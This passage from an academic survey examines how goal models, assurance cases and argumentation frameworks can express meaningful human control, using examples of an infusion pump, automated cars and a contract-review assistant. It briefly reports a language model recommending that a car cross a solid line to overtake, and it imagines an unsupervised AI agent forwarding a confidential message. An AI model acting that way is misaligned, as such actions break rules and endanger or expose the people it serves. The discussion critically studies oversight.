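A transparency module provides information for the other four modules. The justice module directly supports the top claim. It combines three tables, one from each remaining module, that show who gains, who bears risk and whose autonomy the system limits.

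This structure would reveal a concentration of unread approvals at night, which a yearly average can hide. In PRAISE, an analyst who lists night patients as a separate group has to argue that their share of the risk is equitable. The pattern requires this comparison only if somebody thinks of that group.

*AG7*, one of two claims about human control in the autonomy module, is that the system responds appropriately to reasons, meaning that it reacts to the features of the world that people nearby would endorse. For example, a lone passenger at night might not want the robo-taxi to stop for a drunk stag party, and a patient might want the pump to respond to pain but not to a shortage of beds. AG7 resembles the tracking condition but is more definite about whose reasons count. Porter and colleagues leave conflicts between groups for further work.

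*AG9* is the claim that people can physically stop the system, avoid it or take over. The published diagram ends at this claim, but the accompanying text suggests that people would need enough time, knowledge and skill, as well as controls they can reach. The landing at Warsaw, where the crew's reverser levers at first had no effect, suggests another subclaim, that the system responds when people use the controls.

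PRAISE has no module for responsibility. Porter and colleagues consider responsibility complex, with its own methods, particularly in law, and expect a separate responsibility argument to connect to the pattern eventually. A hospital could therefore complete every PRAISE module for its pump and still have to write the argument in the table above. The pattern also has no claim that corresponds to the tracing condition, which requires a particular person with the right understanding.

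The justice module deals with trade-offs in three steps:

1. Remove unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, and a group that takes risks for minimal benefit must receive compensation.
2. Check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, for instance by being inaccessible to disabled passengers.
3. Have specialists and the affected groups, or their representatives, reach agreement on what remains.

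For the last step, Porter and colleagues adapt *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with John Rawls. The participants go back and forth between ethical principles, technical, financial or legal facts, and their own judgements about particular concerns. They adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. In the robo-taxi example, residents might agree if the council publishes air-quality data, and human taxi drivers might agree if they receive retraining.

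This avoids having to fix how much of one consideration offsets another, as a weighted sum requires. But the reasoning takes place in a meeting, and the diagram contains only the claim that the meeting succeeded. That claim is weaker than the one it supports, because people can have a reasonable objection and still agree because they are tired, outnumbered or afraid for their jobs. Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful parties may dominate, and recommend strong representation for vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist. They also insist that PRAISE is neither an algorithm nor a checklist.

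### Who takes part, and what they check

In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) focus more on the process of building an argument than on a ready-made tree. They extend safety arguments to goals such as fairness and accountability, and want developers to build the argument throughout a project. They complain that audits and similar tools arrive "a moment too late", after the important choices have been made. They also want affected people to take part, partly to give the argument moral legitimacy and partly to prevent "ethics washing".

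On the ward, this advice could change the argument. Nurses who joined the project early might mention that their manager dislikes refusals, and the team could then protect the right to refuse. An auditor who read the finished argument would see only the assumption that nurses are free to refuse.

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) begin with users' ethical requirements and ask for evidence, which a separate validator checks. They adapt STPA, a hazard analysis method from safety engineering. For each principle, the analyst lists ethical losses, hazards that could lead to them, and system actions that could create those hazards. The analyst then looks for the causes of those actions and derives constraints, design recommendations and finally requirements.

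One hazard in the worked example is that an AI system gives a wrong explanation. The example ends by requiring the system to display explanations, display how faithful they are to the model, check that the data for measuring faithfulness resemble real inputs, and document its methods. A pump could meet all four requirements while showing a misleading explanation beside an accurate faithfulness score of 12%. The tables let a reader trace each requirement back to the hazard, but they don't show that meeting the requirements removes the hazard.

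Zhou and Chen draw the resulting ethics case in GRL, a goal notation, so that users can follow the graph and confirm that "all ethical hazards are mitigated". In GSN, they could have used a strategy to explain why the four requirements were enough, and a reviewer might have noticed the gap there.

### How safety cases go wrong

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. BAE Systems, the main contractor, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"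 because it had flown successfully for thirty years. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases".

This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and notice evidence for what one already believes. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage it, because their authors set out to show that a system is safe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) acknowledges that some critics consider the bias endemic. An ethics case would face the same pressure, since a hospital that has already paid for the pumps will probably look harder for signs of responsibility than for signs that it is missing.

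Individual steps can also be fallacious. In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real ones. It includes arguing from ignorance, ignoring available counter-evidence and using a word in two senses. For example, the absence of reported tampering with the insulin pump is evidence only if people would probably have noticed and reported it, which is why the second claim, about the pump's own checks, matters.

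Using a word in two senses is a particular danger when the subject is a value. Consider this argument:

1. The nurse is responsible for approving large changes.
2. It is fair to blame whoever is responsible for a large change if it harms the patient.
3. So it is fair to blame the nurse if a large change harms the patient.

In the first line, "responsible" means that the hospital has given her a task. The second line is plausible only if "responsible" means something closer to "culpable". A program that treats "responsible" as a single symbol would accept the argument because its form is valid.

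The Nimrod disaster and the taxonomy show that serious mistakes can survive in real safety cases. They don't show how often this happens, since Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod because it had crashed. They also don't show that the engineers would have reasoned better without a written argument. Having an explicit argument at least allowed Haddon-Cave to find the mistakes, although his review came three years after the crash.

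### Looking for defeaters

The usual reply to these criticisms is that people should search for objections as deliberately as for evidence. *Assurance 2.0* compares defeaters to hazards. Reviewers should look for ways an argument could fail, just as engineers look for ways a machine could cause harm.

*Eliminative argumentation* is a notation built around this idea. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes its three kinds of defeater. Each kind applies to a different part of the pump's argument.

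| Defeater | What it attacks | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The dose doubled overnight, and nobody had decided that it should |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | During the interviews, nurses could read the pump's explanation off the screen |
| Undercutting | The step from premises to conclusion | The manager has told nurses never to refuse a proposal |

The distinction between rebutting and undercutting goes back to the philosopher John Pollock. If a wall looks red, we have a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts that reason without showing that the wall is another colour. Likewise, the manager's order means the nurses' approvals no longer show that somebody is responsible for the treatment, but it doesn't prove that nobody is. Writers use the terms in different ways, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group admits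 that its own standard uses them in more than one way.

*Assurance 2.0* also recommends asking how well the same evidence would support the opposite claim. Suppose 95% of nurses who understood a change can explain it in an interview. If the explanation is still on the screen, perhaps 80% of nurses who did not understand the change can do so too. A successful interview is then weak evidence of understanding, because it is only about 1.2 times as likely for a nurse who understood the change as for one who did not (0.95 ÷ 0.80). With the screen off, the 80% might drop to 10%, and a successful interview would be 9.5 times as likely for a nurse who understood the change.

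Some researchers measure confidence by counting resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that a *Baconian probability* has the form *x*|*y*, where *x* is the number of defeaters resolved and *y* is the total number. If the hospital fixes the interviews and adds a limit on cumulative changes but leaves the manager's order in place, it scores 2|3. It could raise this to 9|10 by adding and answering seven trivial objections, but nurses would be no freer to refuse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends recording each defeater's severity and the reasons for including or dismissing it, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

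Sources also disagree about how much of an argument a defeater undermines. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group leaves this to expert judgement. In one of its examples, a goal still stands after losing one of its supporting claims, but with weaker support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a stricter rule from Assurance 2.0. Every claim above a defeater, up to the top of the argument, counts as unsupported until people refute the defeater or accept it as a residual doubt.

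The strict rule makes it harder to ignore an inconvenient objection. But somebody will nearly always have an objection to an argument about values that others can't refute to everyone's satisfaction, so most ethical arguments would have to end in accepted doubts. It then matters a great deal who accepts them. An engineering manager can reasonably accept a small doubt about a test report, but it is much less clear that a manager can accept, on a patient's behalf, a doubt about whether anyone is responsible for her treatment.

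### Giving attacks a formal meaning

Another objection is that these diagrams have no precise meaning. A program can tell that a GSN goal has no evidence beneath it, but the text in the boxes is ordinary language. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) represents GSN in a machine-readable form, which helps with searching and managing large arguments. *Certus* (2025) provides a language for defining how confidence passes from one claim to another. Defeaters lower that confidence, and the software checks that the user's formulas treat them sensibly. With both, people still supply the moral content and decide how confident to be in it.

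It is unclear whether more formality would help. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) summarises Patrick Graydon's survey of twenty studies that proposed formal assurance arguments. Many of these studies speculated about the benefits without providing evidence.

Research on computational argumentation instead leaves the inside of each argument informal and gives a precise meaning to the attacks between arguments. In computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory, a framework is a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. In simple cases, we accept an argument if we reject everything that attacks it, and reject it if we accept something that attacks it.

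Trevor Bench-Capon added values in 2003. In a *value-based argumentation framework*, each argument promotes a value, and each *audience* ranks the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of the attacker. For the pump, take two arguments that attack each other:

- **P:** The pump should wait for a nurse, so that people remain responsible. (*Responsibility*)
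- **Q:** The pump should act now, because the patient is in severe pain. (*Relief of suffering*)

An audience that ranks responsibility higher accepts P and rejects Q. An audience with the opposite ranking accepts Q and rejects P. Now suppose someone adds a factual argument:

- **S:** A nurse will be at the bed within seconds, so waiting causes hardly any extra pain. (*Truth*)

S attacks Q. If every audience ranks truth first, the attack succeeds, so everyone rejects Q and accepts P. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively* acceptable if every audience accepts it, and *subjectively* acceptable if at least one does. A hospital could use this test to find out whether a dispute about the pump depends on people's values or might end once they agree on the facts.

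Unlike the value labels on the body-sensor rules, these labels affect the result. Before anyone adds S, an audience that ranks responsibility first, relief of suffering second and profit last accepts P. If someone relabels P as promoting *profit*, the same audience rejects it. But the calculation takes every label as given, so an argument for green pumps would benefit from the label "responsibility" just as much as P does. The ranking is also crude, because an audience that puts responsibility first prefers it whether the patient waits ten seconds or ten hours.

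People can challenge a label with an *argument scheme*, a common pattern of reasoning with a list of critical questions. *TRACE* (2026) describes a catalogue of about sixty such schemes by Douglas Walton and colleagues, in which each question points to a way the argument could fail. Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon developed a scheme for deciding what to do: in these circumstances, we should perform this action, which leads to new circumstances, which achieve a goal, which promotes a value. One of its critical questions is whether the goal does promote the value. KAOS can't express this link between goal and value, and GSN leaves it in a justification.

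### Arguments attached to a goal model

*RationalGRL*, a framework published in 2021, brings schemes and critical questions into GRL. Standard GRL has *belief* elements for recording reasons, but authors can't attach them to links, for example to explain why logging approvals contributes to accountability. In RationalGRL, every element and link of the goal model is an argument that others can attack.

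Answering a critical question can introduce, disable or replace an element of the model. If the answer to "does the task contribute to the softgoal?" is no, the software disables the link. If a name is unclear, people can replace it, as when the designers of a traffic simulator changed "set car influx" to "set car influx per road". A nurse could similarly get "approval" changed to "informed approval", and the argument for the change would stay attached to the element, where anyone who later wanted to delete "informed" would find it.

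The framework's list of questions is based on more than four hours of recorded discussion among students designing the traffic simulator. The starting point was a simplified version of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme that leaves out the value and ends at the goal. But the students rarely argued using the full pattern. They proposed things, questioned them and made counterclaims. The analysis found 159 claims about elements and links, more than half of them about the system's tasks, and 41 critical questions and counterarguments, 23 of which concerned whether something was relevant or clearly named.

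These results are good evidence that the questions reflect how designers talk about ordinary software. They tell us less about disputes over values, because a traffic simulator for a university course hardly raises any. RationalGRL's list includes the question "Is the softgoal a legitimate softgoal?", and a negative answer disables the softgoal. A patient could use this question to challenge speed of treatment as an aim, or a manager could use it to challenge accountability. The analysis of the students' discussions records no one asking this question.

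## Moral reasons and understanding

Goals about an approval lock or a log entry are fairly easy to write. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts, and the tracing condition requires at least one suitably placed person to understand the system. Both look much harder to express, though analysts can encode more of tracking than a simple argument suggests. For tracing, they can name the required state of mind but have to rely on indirect evidence that the person has it.

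### Two pumps with the same behaviours

Suppose a ward has two infusion pumps. The first switches to a low dose range when a nurse records that a patient's breathing is weak. The second switches to the low range when the patient has a billing code under which the insurer pays for less of the drug. On this ward, the billing office gives that code to exactly the patients whose records mention weak breathing, so the two pumps have always treated patients alike. This seems to show that goals can't capture tracking:

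1. A KAOS goal is a set of behaviours, and a system satisfies it if every behaviour the system can produce is in the set.
2. So two systems with the same behaviours satisfy the same goals.
3. The two pumps have the same behaviours.
4. The first pump responds to the nurse's reason for caution, and the second responds to a billing rule.
5. So no goal can separate a pump that tracks her reason from one that doesn't.

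The mistake is in the third step. The pumps have behaved alike so far, but the first step concerns everything they *can* do. If the billing office changed its practice, the second pump would start lowering the wrong patients' doses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define tracking with such unrealised cases in mind. In one of their examples, a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are near a target. The system must report children if they are there and must not report them if they aren't. An analyst can write a similar pair of goals for the pump:

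- **T1:** Weak ⇒ Low
- **T2:** ¬Weak ⇒ ¬Low

Here Weak means that a nurse has recorded weak breathing, and Low means that the pump is using the low range. The second pump can violate T1 because it would give a normal dose to a patient with weak breathing and a different code, even if the ward has never had such a patient. Once the nurse's reason is a monitored variable, the model can represent the difference between the two pumps.

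This result is easily lost if the analyst lists the ward's billing practice as a domain property, so that patients have the code exactly when their breathing is weak. Then the rule "patients with the code get the low range" entails T1, is consistent with the domain and is needed for the proof, so it passes all three tests for a correct refinement of the nurse's goal. The analyst should exclude from the domain properties any coincidence that would end if a clerk changed a form, but must know the ward to recognise one.

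Some influences stay hidden even then. Suppose the low range is 1 to 3 milligrams an hour, and a third pump gives 3 to patients with generous insurers and 1 to everyone else. Each history satisfies T1 and T2. To see the fault, we have to compare the doses in two histories that are otherwise alike except for the insurer. A KAOS goal classifies histories one at a time, so an analyst could exclude this pump only by fixing the exact dose for every case. A notation that could express requirements comparing histories would help. The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call such requirements *hyperproperties*, and security researchers use them to specify that secret data must not influence public output.

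If two pumps would act alike in every possible situation, their behaviour covaries with the same reasons, and in that sense both pumps track those reasons. The tracking condition draws on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, which focuses on the mechanism that produces an action, so their followers might still want to examine how each pump works internally. Engineers can do this by inspecting the software, but KAOS goals describe only behaviour.

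### Changing the reasons to see what happens

Logs from the ward can't distinguish the first two pumps, so someone has to vary the reasons and observe the response. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI models that look at a traffic scene and recommend what an automated car should do. The car is behind a cyclist on a road where a double solid line forbids overtaking. In earlier research, most experts recommended overtaking anyway when the road was clear.

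The team asked each of three versions of GPT-4.1 for a decision 30 times. The models never overtook when they were given only a description of their role. The team then added an account of thirteen kinds of reasons, including safety, legality, efficiency and comfort. The largest model overtook every time when it was given these reasons and told to think step by step. The team also put an oncoming car into the scene, varied the circumstances, and estimated how much each change matters by itself.

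| Circumstances | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point: the oncoming car is 1.7 seconds from a collision | 12.4% |
| The oncoming car is 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle is waiting behind | 34.9% |
| The car has followed the cyclist for 24 seconds, not 12 | 11.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 5.6% |
| The model may explain its decision in only a few sentences | 0.2% |

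The larger gap has the effect a good driver would want. The last row is troubling, because a limit on the length of an explanation is no reason to stay behind a cyclist, just as snow in the background is no evidence that an animal is a wolf. The limit also had opposite effects in different traffic. With no other traffic, it raised overtaking from 77% to 97% of runs, but with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, it cut overtaking from 93% to zero.

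Suryana and colleagues conclude that the model responds to reasons, though unevenly. The evidence supports this for the size of the gap, but it doesn't show which of the thirteen reasons made the difference, because the team always supplied them together. Some of the agreement with the experts also came from the team choosing the model and prompt for that agreement. The models were already old when the team tested them, so we can infer little about current ones from the percentages. The method is more durable, and a hospital could use it on its pumps by changing the breathing record but not the billing code, and then the reverse.

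### Reasons the model leaves out

A monitored variable can represent a reason only if somebody thought of that reason beforehand. Suppose a dying patient wants to be awake when his daughter arrives at four o'clock. A nurse would immediately see a reason to postpone a dose that would put him to sleep. The pump's model has no variable for visits, so the pump would act the same whether or not she was coming. A more expressive notation would not help, because the analysts didn't think of this reason when they decided what the model would contain.

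They could add a hold button, with the goal that the pump waits whenever a nurse presses the button, whatever her reason. This is simple to formalise, and it makes the pump responsive to reasons nobody listed. The button helps the patient only if the nurse has heard about the visit, knows an increase is due, and presses it in time. Alternatively, the hospital could limit where the pump works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars separate lanes if they can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. A hospital could decide not to use the pump for patients near the end of life, when such personal reasons are common.

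Other reasons are in the model, but their force varies with context. A patient's request for less of a drug normally favours a lower dose. If the drug has confused him, the request may be a symptom, and if he has calmly repeated it for weeks, it may deserve more weight than usual. A contribution link can't represent this variation well because it has a single strength. Notations with exceptions or defeaters do better because analysts can write a separate rule for each context they know about. Particularists would expect any such list of rules to remain incomplete. If they are right, the remaining loss comes from fixing the content in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the required degree of responsiveness varies. They think a robot in healthcare should respond more to a person's distress than a robot in a commercial setting, so a threshold that is correct in one setting may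 be wrong in another.

Sometimes the reasons do not settle what to do, for instance when the values behind two options are incommensurable. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that such cases make both tracking and tracing harder to achieve. A goal can permit either option, because its set can include histories of both kinds, but the pump still has to do one or the other. If a programmer's default decides which, the choice may not reflect anyone's reasons about the patient.

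### Whose reasons count

The examples so far mostly treat the nurse's reasons as the relevant ones, but patients, doctors and managers have reasons too. An analyst can record these in i*, though somebody still has to decide whose reasons to include. Claim AG7 in the PRAISE pattern refers to the people near the system, while the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count.

In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) selected three people for the cyclist case and gave each a score between 0 and 1 for how well the car's behaviour fits that person's reasons.

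| Person | Reason | When the score begins to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Compliance with traffic rules | The car crosses the centre line |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | The car comes within 8 metres, or stays that close for more than 5 seconds |
| Driver | Arriving quickly | The car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist |

If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path. In a simulation without these scores, the car followed the cyclist the whole way and arrived after 35 seconds. With the scores, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car then crossed into the other lane, overtook, and arrived after 18 seconds.

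This is a good demonstration that engineers can connect people's reasons to a working controller, but choosing the numbers also involves moral decisions. The policymaker's score for a car *x* metres over the line is e^(−0.2*x). This treats a prohibition as a matter of degree, so a car one metre over still scores 0.82 and triggers nothing. The list of three people also leaves out the oncoming driver, who has an obvious interest in what happens in the other lane.

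The driver's score also leaves out the individual driver's reasons, despite its name. Somebody rushing to a hospital and somebody enjoying the view get the same score after the same wait, so the car would have done the same thing if this driver's reasons had been different. The score is based on research on how long drivers generally tolerate such delays, which may be enough if the relevant reasons are those of a typical driver or of the designers. To track the reasons of the person in the car, the engineers would need another variable, perhaps set by a "no hurry" button.

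*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) contrasts the tracking of human reasons with rigid ethical frameworks built on predefined rules. But it also turns those reasons into predefined thresholds, which makes the contrast less sharp. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds miss much of how people drive, such as judging visibility in hilly country. They also say that the scores reveal a conflict without resolving it. When the driver's impatience triggers a new search, the planner can lower its penalty for using the forbidden lane. Suryana and colleagues leave it to future work to find a systematic way of choosing between people's reasons.

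### Where different kinds of reasons would sit

Reasons also differ in their distance from an action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio's distinction between *proximal* and *distal* reasons. Proximal reasons are close to an action in time and narrow in content, such as an intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more remote and broader, and include plans, values and the commitments that come with a role. A self-driving car may brake and merge faultlessly and still fail to track its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

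A second distinction concerns whether a reason is any good. *Normative* reasons favour an action, roughly speaking, and *motivating* reasons are those for which someone acts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). Since Baum and colleagues point out that proximal and distal reasons can each be of either kind, there are four combinations. On the ward, they might look like this:

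| | Motivating reason | Normative reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Proximal** | The nurse approves a dose now because she wants to finish her notes | The patient is in severe pain now |
| **Distal** | The manager wants quieter nights | The patient has asked to stay alert for as long as possible |

A goal tree seems well suited to showing the distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons appear at the bottom, as variables that the pump monitors, and distal reasons appear higher up, as goals or softgoals. Asking WHY leads from the proximal reasons to the distal ones. But the pump acts only on the requirements at the bottom. If the doctors change a patient's treatment from cure to comfort, the higher goals require different doses, but the pump continues as before until somebody revises its requirements. Whether it tracks the doctors' plan therefore depends on the people who maintain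 the model.

Analysts could repair this particular loss by making the treatment plan itself a monitored variable. For distal reasons in general, the remedy is regular revision. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes how designers, regulators and society can control automated cars from a distance by explicitly updating them.

Baum and colleagues develop the idea for AI agents that act for long periods without supervision. One of their examples is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. A human assistant would learn her priorities through training and conversation, and she could ask whether he understood why confidentiality mattered. She has to write her priorities down in advance for the agent, inspect what it did, and revise the instructions. This seems sensible, but it corrects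 mistakes after they have happened, so revised instructions do little for a student whose confidential message the agent has already forwarded.

Normative reasons are harder to represent. An analyst can enter the manager's wish for quiet nights as her goal in i*, or as a goal for the whole ward in KAOS, but neither notation can show that she is wrong to want them at the patients' expense. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the difference between motivating and normative reasons is crucial for tracking. Others had interpreted the tracking condition to concern something close to motivating reasons, but Veluwenkamp argues that systems must track normative reasons and that tracking the wrong kind is morally problematic.

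Suppose a pump learns from approvals, and one nurse approves most dose increases because sedated patients ring less often. The more precisely the pump learned to respond to her actual reasons, the more heavily it would sedate patients.

The two interpretations can also lead to opposite verdicts on the same machine. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the indiscriminate weapon in the commander's unlawful attack meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's bad reasons. If tracking requires responding to good reasons, the weapon presumably fails, since it doesn't respond to the strong reasons against the attack. A goal model of the weapon would be the same under both interpretations.

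The hurried passenger in *CARE-Drive* raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suryana and colleagues expected hurry to make overtaking more likely and were surprised that it made overtaking less likely. But impatience may be a poor reason to cross a solid line in front of an oncoming car. If so, ignoring the passenger would have been right, and the experiment can't show whether becoming more cautious was a fault.

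Labelling some reasons "normative" would not change which behaviours satisfy a goal, and an argument notation would only give people a place to dispute the label. This problem would remain even if the content were not fixed in advance, because a nurse at the bedside who knows all the facts would still have to judge whether the patient's wish to stay alert outweighs his pain.

### Understanding as a requirement

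Logic is useful for one part of the tracing condition, that a single person must understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each half of the condition is true of somebody, yet nobody satisfies both. An analyst can express the difference exactly. Let K(*x*) mean that *x* understands the system and R(*x*) that *x* understands their own responsibility for it:

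- **Too weak:** for some *x*, K(*x*), and for some *y*, R(*y*)
- **What tracing requires:** for some *x*, both K(*x*) and R(*x*)

A hospital that kept one list of trained staff and another of responsible staff might satisfy the first formula and never check the second.

The hospital then needs evidence that K is true of a particular nurse. A training record shows that she attended a course. A test shows that she could answer certain questions on the day she took it. The time she takes to approve a change gives only an upper limit on how long she spent reading.

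Whether a nurse understands the machine also depends on which one she is using. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't. Similarly, a nurse's certificate may no longer be evidence that she understands the pump after the manufacturer updates it. The analyst can fix this by linking each certificate to a software version.

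Endorsement is even harder. A signature records that the nurse agreed to use the pump on the day she signed. She may have lost confidence in it since then and kept approving its proposals because everyone else does. The hospital could ask her to sign again every month, but she might do that out of habit too.

A better test of understanding uses the idea behind tracking. If a nurse understands the pump's proposals, she should approve good ones and refuse bad ones. So the hospital could occasionally plant a faulty proposal, which the pump would not carry out even if she approved it. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the nurses approved 12 of 40 planted proposals, the hospital would know that they had missed 30% of the faulty ones, which it could not learn from training records.

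The other 28 refusals would be weaker evidence, because some nurses might refuse any number that looks unusual without knowing what is wrong with it. Planting subtler faults would reduce this doubt, as would asking nurses to explain their refusals. The hospital would have to decide how subtle to make the faults and how much of the nurses' time to use.

### Twenty-four drivers and a silent failure

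Researchers at Delft have tried to measure control and understanding while people use a machine. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers into a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept a constant speed of 50 km/h and partly steered itself while overtaking slower traffic on a two-way road. Each driver completed one manual trial and eight with automation, four in each of two modes:

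- In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time.
- In *traded control*, the automation steers until the driver turns the wheel with enough force, and then gives up control until the driver relaxes.

In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him, and would hit him unless the driver intervened. After each trial, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including that they had enough control, that the car understood their intentions, and that they felt responsible. George and colleagues compared these ratings with what the drivers had done.

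The data confirmed one of the fifteen predicted relationships between ratings and behaviour. Drivers felt better understood by the car when their steering conflicted less with the automation's. Another relationship was significant but opposite to the prediction: drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported more control.

Drivers reacted faster under shared control and also seemed to feel more in control in that mode. This doesn't fit the natural explanation of complacency, that people who feel in control may pay less attention. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like control. The result could also be due to chance. Fifteen tests at the usual 5% level produce 0.75 false positives on average if there are no real effects, so other researchers should repeat this result before anyone relies on it.

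The finding about being understood is statistically stronger, and it may be more important for requirements. The automation followed a recorded path and never adapted to the drivers, so it could not have understood their intentions. They felt understood when the path happened to suit them. A manufacturer who adopted "drivers feel that the car understands them" as a requirement could meet it by making the steering gentler.

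George and colleagues caution that feeling in control doesn't prove that someone is in control. Their participants, aged 23 to 36, came from a university community. The drivers had no brake pedal, and the researchers had warned them that the automation might miss objects. They rated their responsibility as high in both modes, which may show only that people accept responsibility when told they have it, even if the machine makes it hard to act on.

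The study also gives reason for caution about using response times. Taking ten seconds is a good sign when a nurse is reading an explanation before an approval, but disastrous when a driver is heading towards a motorcyclist. Anyone setting a requirement on response time therefore needs a reason to think that slower or faster is better for the task. The planted failures are the most useful part of the design for anyone writing requirements, because they test whether people can correct the machine and don't depend on how people feel about it.

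### Judgement outside the model

Defenders of goal models can reply that the notations are meant to support moral judgement and need not contain it. A patient's chart contains no clinical judgement, but doctors would make worse decisions without the chart. Similarly, a good model can direct people to the billing code, the list of three people whose reasons the car considers, or the assumption that a nurse understands what she approves. They can then ask questions that they could not have answered from the notation.

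This defence is convincing for models that people read and revise, but less so for the parts of a model that become software. When the pump acts on its requirements at night, the analysts who wrote them are not there, so their judgement affects the patient only as far as they managed to write it down.

Baum and colleagues combine instructions written in advance with conditions under which an AI agent must stop and hand over to a person, such as high uncertainty. This brings human judgement back in the cases where somebody expected to need it. While the dying patient is waiting for his daughter, his pulse and the proposed dose may both look normal, so the pump would not stop. He would be awake at four for her visit only if a nurse had heard about it and pressed hold.

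## Evidence from analysts and readers

For goal models and assurance cases to support people's judgement, analysts have to write them well, and the nurses, patients and workers whose values are at stake have to be able to read and dispute them. Researchers have studied both tasks, mostly with students and on a small scale.

### Crossing system patterns with roles

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, derive requirements for human oversight from *responsibility gaps*, situations in which nobody could fairly be held to account for what a system does. They trace these gaps to mismatches between how a system works and the roles people have around it. An analyst therefore describes the system and the roles separately, then combines the descriptions.

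The system's *pattern* depends on how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see.

| | Reasoning mostly visible | Reasoning mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent intervention** | Co-generation | Blind steering |
| **Little intervention** | Review and approve | Autonomous generation |

A person's *role* depends on their authority and on how they interact with the system. The five common roles are operator, maintainer, reviewer, coordinator and auditor. Analysts can add other factors, such as the sensitivity of the data or a reviewer's workload.

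The table crosses four patterns with five roles, and each of its twenty cells names a gap. For example, an operator who steers a system without understanding its reasoning faces an "epistemic gap". The infusion pump, which shows its reasons and waits, fits "review and approve", with the nurse as reviewer. The gap listed there is that the reviewer may depend on partial or unreliable evidence from the system. This is close to the obstacle of a misleading explanation, so an analyst could find that obstacle by looking up the cell. No cell mentions a manager who dislikes refusals, so the analyst would have to think of that and add it.

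Mao and colleagues also write the method in symbols. The set of gaps, G, is P × R, all pairings of a pattern with a role, and the requirements are f(G), some function of the gaps. The notation is less formal than it looks, because f stands for the analyst's own work. The definition also counts every pairing as a gap, even when users see all of a system's reasoning and intervene constantly, so the table lists possible gaps for an analyst to check.

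### A contract-review assistant

The worked example is a law firm's AI assistant that flags risks in draft contracts and proposes revisions. It does most of its analysis without human intervention, people can't easily trace its suggestions to legal rules, and mistakes can be expensive. It therefore fits the autonomous generation pattern, with high sensitivity as an extra factor. The reviewer is a paralegal who checks each suggestion, and the coordinator is a senior lawyer who oversees the process.

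The paralegal has an "accountability gap", because she approves revisions that she can't fully verify. The lawyer has an "ownership gap", because several people share responsibility and nobody clearly accepts it. The analyst takes these findings through the five steps of ordinary goal modelling:

1. *Identify the main goal.* People review and approve the assistant's revisions on the basis of transparent and traceable evidence.
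2. *Refine it.* One subgoal is to validate each revision, and another is to supply explanations, confidence indicators and sources.
3. *Assign agents.* The paralegal validates, and the assistant explains.
4. *Find obstacles.* The paralegal may be unable to see the assistant's reasoning, and the assistant may not keep track of its evidence.
5. *Derive requirements.* The assistant must display sources, confidence and short summaries of its reasoning, and must keep detailed logs. The paralegal must check that the evidence supports each change, and the lawyer must audit the logs periodically.

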